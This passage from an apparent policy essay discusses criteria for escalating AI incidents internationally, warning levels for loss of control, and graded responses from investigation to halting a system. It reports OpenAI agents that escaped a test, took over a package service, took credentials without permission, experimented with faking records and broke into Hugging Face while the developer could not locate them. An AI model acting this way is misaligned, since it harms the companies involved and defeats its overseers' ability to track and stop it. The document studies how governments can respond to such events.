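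A near-miss that reaches the end of the flowchart can lead only to an alert. It must have been capable of causing severe harm, and the same failure must plausibly affect other developers or countries. Luck still influences the result, because the same failure might lead to escalation if it caused severe harm. This seems a reasonable compromise, because other governments can check their own systems after an alert without sending anyone to help.

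Gomez and colleagues also recommend starting with the worst plausible estimate of how much harm is permanent, then lowering it as facts arrive. This protects against dismissing a serious event too early, but it will produce false alarms. They acknowledge that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and reduce confidence in the system, so assessors record how sure they are that AI was a cause. Assessors who are unsure keep the case open while they look for better evidence.

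When Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases, five escalated, two produced alerts and three needed no international action. One of the three was OpenAI's failure to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, which would have rated at the top of the severity scale, but the draft criteria excluded military systems. The final proposal drops that exclusion.

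The Hugging Face break-in is a good further test because it came three months after the proposal. OpenAI could have shut down its agents, but for days it did not know where they were. A strict reader might conclude that OpenAI retained control, in which case the break-in would probably produce an alert unless the harm had crossed a border. A reader who thinks a developer cannot control agents it has lost track of would escalate immediately. The criterion should settle this by requiring the developer to know where its agents are running.

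### Tracking warnings of lost control

An official may also want to know whether separate incidents add up to a growing danger. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven behaviours to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing an unintended goal, and gradually drifting away from intended behaviour. They then set warning levels from 0 to 5:

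| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours observed |
| 1 | Behaviours seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across different real uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale |

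The most important threshold is between levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says people can still intervene and correct course at level 3, but may start to lose this ability at level 4. A government should therefore have its strongest measures ready by level 3. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can respond.

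The levels are hard to apply. The Hugging Face break-in began in a controlled test, which points to level 1. But the agents also took credentials without permission, experimented with faking records and did measurable harm to a real company, which are signs of level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who deliberately give no rating for the present, join many of the signs with "and/or", so two assessors could defend very different ratings. Before a government attaches legal consequences to the levels, it should specify which signs are required and have several people independently rate the same past incidents.

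### Matching the response to the event

Governments have options between doing nothing and halting AI development. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US experts to assess 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The experts were not very optimistic about any of them. They rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions as the least. The survey ended in February 2025, before the incidents of 2026, so opinions about what is feasible may have changed. The results still suggest that governments should prepare the stricter measures well before they need them.

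In the table below, "close" means that a plausible estimate puts the conditional probability of disaster at 1 in 1,000 or more. US nuclear regulators use this threshold to classify a precursor as significant, but a different threshold may be appropriate for AI.

| Response | Use it when | End it when |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The feared outcome is severe, even if the event happened only once and was not close | Investigators can explain which barriers failed and why the chain stopped |
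| Require disclosure | The event was close, has happened before, or exposed a flaw that other developers may share | Other developers have checked for the flaw |
| Restrict the activity | The feared outcome is severe, and the event was close or recurred after staff knew of the problem | Independent testers have tried and failed to break the repaired barriers |
| Halt the system | The feared outcome is irreversible, and the event was close or the developer cannot confirm that it can stop the system | The developer has shown that it can find and stop every copy, and outsiders agree that the cause is fixed |

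An official can apply the table in four steps:

1. Record the feared outcome, how close the event came and how often it has happened, if possible before learning how much harm it did.
2. Choose the strongest response whose conditions the event meets.
3. Compare the estimated risk with the action threshold for that response. If plausible estimates fall on both sides, prefer the option that is easier to undo.
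4. Set a date on which any restriction or halt will lapse unless the official renews it, and repeat the assessment if new harm or new evidence appears.

A halt works only if people know how to carry it out. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* therefore calls for comprehensive emergency protocols. A developer could rehearse a shutdown the way a school holds fire drills.

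In July 2026, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken over the package service. Colleagues had already seen related behaviour in May. By the table's criteria, that recurrence would have been enough to justify restricting hacking tests until outsiders had tested the rebuilt service by attacking it. OpenAI instead resumed the tests within days, and the Hugging Face break-in followed.

If both analysts regarded a lasting escape as irreversible, the one who estimated its chance at 1 in 100 would have halted the prototype after the break-in, while the one who estimated it at 1 in 17,000 would have kept only the restriction on tests. Pausing one unreleased model for a few weeks is easy to undo, so the third step favours the halt.
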